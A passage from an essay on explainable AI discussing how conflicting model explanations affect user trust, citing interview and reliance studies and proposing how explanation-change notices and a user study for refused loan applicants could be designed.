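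People may react more strongly when they see conflicting explanations side by side. Swamy reports interviews with 15 education experts, who considered three cases in which two teaching assistants disagreed about a student, then three in which two models disagreed. Both models had the same design and an accuracy of 96.65%. As the disagreement grew, the experts trusted fewer of the models, but their trust in the assistants stayed the same. Three of the 15 could not imagine two models of the same design reaching the same prediction for different reasons, although retraining experiments show that this is common.

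The study is small, and in the third example the two sources disagreed about both the prediction and the reasons. But trust in the models had already dropped considerably in the second example, where only the reasons differed. This fits the older finding that most people distrusted Lakkaraju and Bastani's tool for exploring several explanations. It also fits studies cited by Bove and colleagues, in which conflicting explanations confused users and lowered their trust.

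Distrust can be useful when the model is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of a language model's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. People agreed with these answers less often, though still 69.7% of the time. The experiment didn't include contradictory explanations of correct answers, so it can't show whether people would have rejected those too. Unlike a contradiction within one explanation, a difference between two models' explanations isn't necessarily a sign of faulty reasoning.

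These findings suggest that a notice should say what changed and why. Wang and Yin recommend this because users may otherwise reject an unfamiliar reason that reflects a real discovery. For the customer of the affected branch, "we corrected an error in our records" is much more useful than "our explanations may change". For the applicant with two routes, the notice could say that both routes had always been almost equally short.

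These experiments did not include refused applicants deciding what to do next, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. A direct test would give some applicants only the nearest counterfactual, and others the same counterfactual along with the second route and the retraining results. Researchers could then ask what each group believed about the bank's model and whether they planned to raise their income, pay off debt or give up.
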